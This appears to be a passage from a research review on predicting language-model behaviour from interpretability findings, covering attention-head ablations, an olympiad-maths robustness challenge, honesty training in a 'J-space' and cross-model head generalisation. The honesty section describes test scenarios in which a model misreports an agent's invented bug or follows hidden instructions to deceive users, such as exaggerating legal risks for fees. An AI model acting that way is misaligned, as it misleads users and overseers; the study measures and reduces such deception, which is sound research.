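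An attention head can therefore be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that the best predictors are features that affect the answer, because the two teams were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task to learn which heads tended to go with which rule, while Huang and colleagues compared a single model's right and wrong answers. Correlations across models will be hard to use for the largest models, because nobody is going to train hundreds of versions of Kimi K3 to find them.

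Ablating attention heads only on familiar inputs can make them look unimportant. In the bracket models, the same change to attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the change on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

### A competition on mathematical reasoning

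Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe a competition to make such forecasts for much stronger models. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge receive a problem X, a model M that solves it, and a type of change Δ, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. They have to predict

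0 if M gets most of the changed versions of X wrong, and 1 otherwise.

For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question, so the organisers can generate as many new versions as they need. They planned to use 180 problems and at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 cases for developing methods and 240 for the final test. They leave out cases where the effect of a change is unclear.

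Small changes to a problem can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Rewording one geometry problem lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, from 100% to 60%. Typing errors in another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. The organisers present these as examples, not as typical results.

They also tested two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the model's activations predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error overlap, but there is no evidence here that reading activations works better than measuring uncertainty. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December, where the organisers planned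 to present the final results.

The rules allow entrants to use weights, activations, token probabilities or any other statistic. A winning method could therefore predict failures without explaining them. To show that knowing a mechanism helped, an entrant would have to beat the best method that uses only outputs.

### A prediction about training

A mechanism can also suggest how a new kind of training will affect a model. Forecasts of where emergent misalignment will appear have used the similarity between prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead derives a prediction from the J-space. If a model reasons silently with representations of words it could say, then training it to change what it would say if interrupted should also change its behaviour without an interruption.

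The researchers tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with what they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Collect 10,000 unfinished tasks and stop the model partway through each one.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Then delete the principles from the prompt.
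4. Fine-tune the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any other part of the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. In another 100, the model had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

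After training, representations of words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space before the model began its answer. To check whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the lens vectors for 176 such words in the bug test and 63 in the role-play test.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original model, vectors removed | Trained model, vectors removed |
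|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model more honest in both tests, as predicted. That alone is weak support for the J-space account, because one might expect training on reflections about honesty to make a model more honest even without the account. The ablation in the bug test is much stronger support, since it removed most of the improvement and did not affect the original model. In the role-play test, removing the vectors made both models more deceptive, and the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must depend on something else, which could include other words in the J-space. The account predicted only the direction of the change, not its size.

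### From one dataset to another

All these forecasts assume that the model uses the same mechanism on new inputs, or that researchers can tell when it does not. The bracket models show that this assumption can fail. Some heads had attended to violations only when the last bracket was itself a violation. None of the unfamiliar strings ended in a violation, yet a quarter of these heads switched to attending to violations consistently on those strings.

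Some one-layer models also accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Other one-layer models seemed to follow the same rule for a time during training and then stop. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Researchers could correctly describe how such a model handles every familiar string and still wrongly predict how it handles unfamiliar ones.

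testingthewaters raises this concern about neuron labels and proposes checking them on unusual text, including random words, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and prompts designed to get round a model's rules. Another suggestion is to use texts that developers emphasise late in training, such as a constitution. The post reports no experiments.

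### From one model to another

Reverse-engineering would also take less work if a finding about one model helped to predict how another works. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers first have to say what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism. He lists five ways in which components of different models might correspond:

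- functional: they do the same job
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy similar regions, or have similar structures, in the space of weights

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first step of the mechanism for copying repeated text. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. For each head, he calculated its average attention from one token to the token before:

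R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

Strong previous-token attention usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the models. The larger models' scores rose earlier and more steeply, and reached higher values. The positions of the heads varied much more than the timing, especially between models of different sizes.

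Someone who has studied one Pythia model can therefore predict that another will develop such a head, and roughly when, but will have to search for it in the new model. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so researchers would also have to check what the heads contribute to the output. His models share a basic design and training text, so they are more likely to agree with each other than models from different developers are. A forecast based on how GPT-2 recalls facts, for instance, could point researchers to the wrong components in models based on Qwen.
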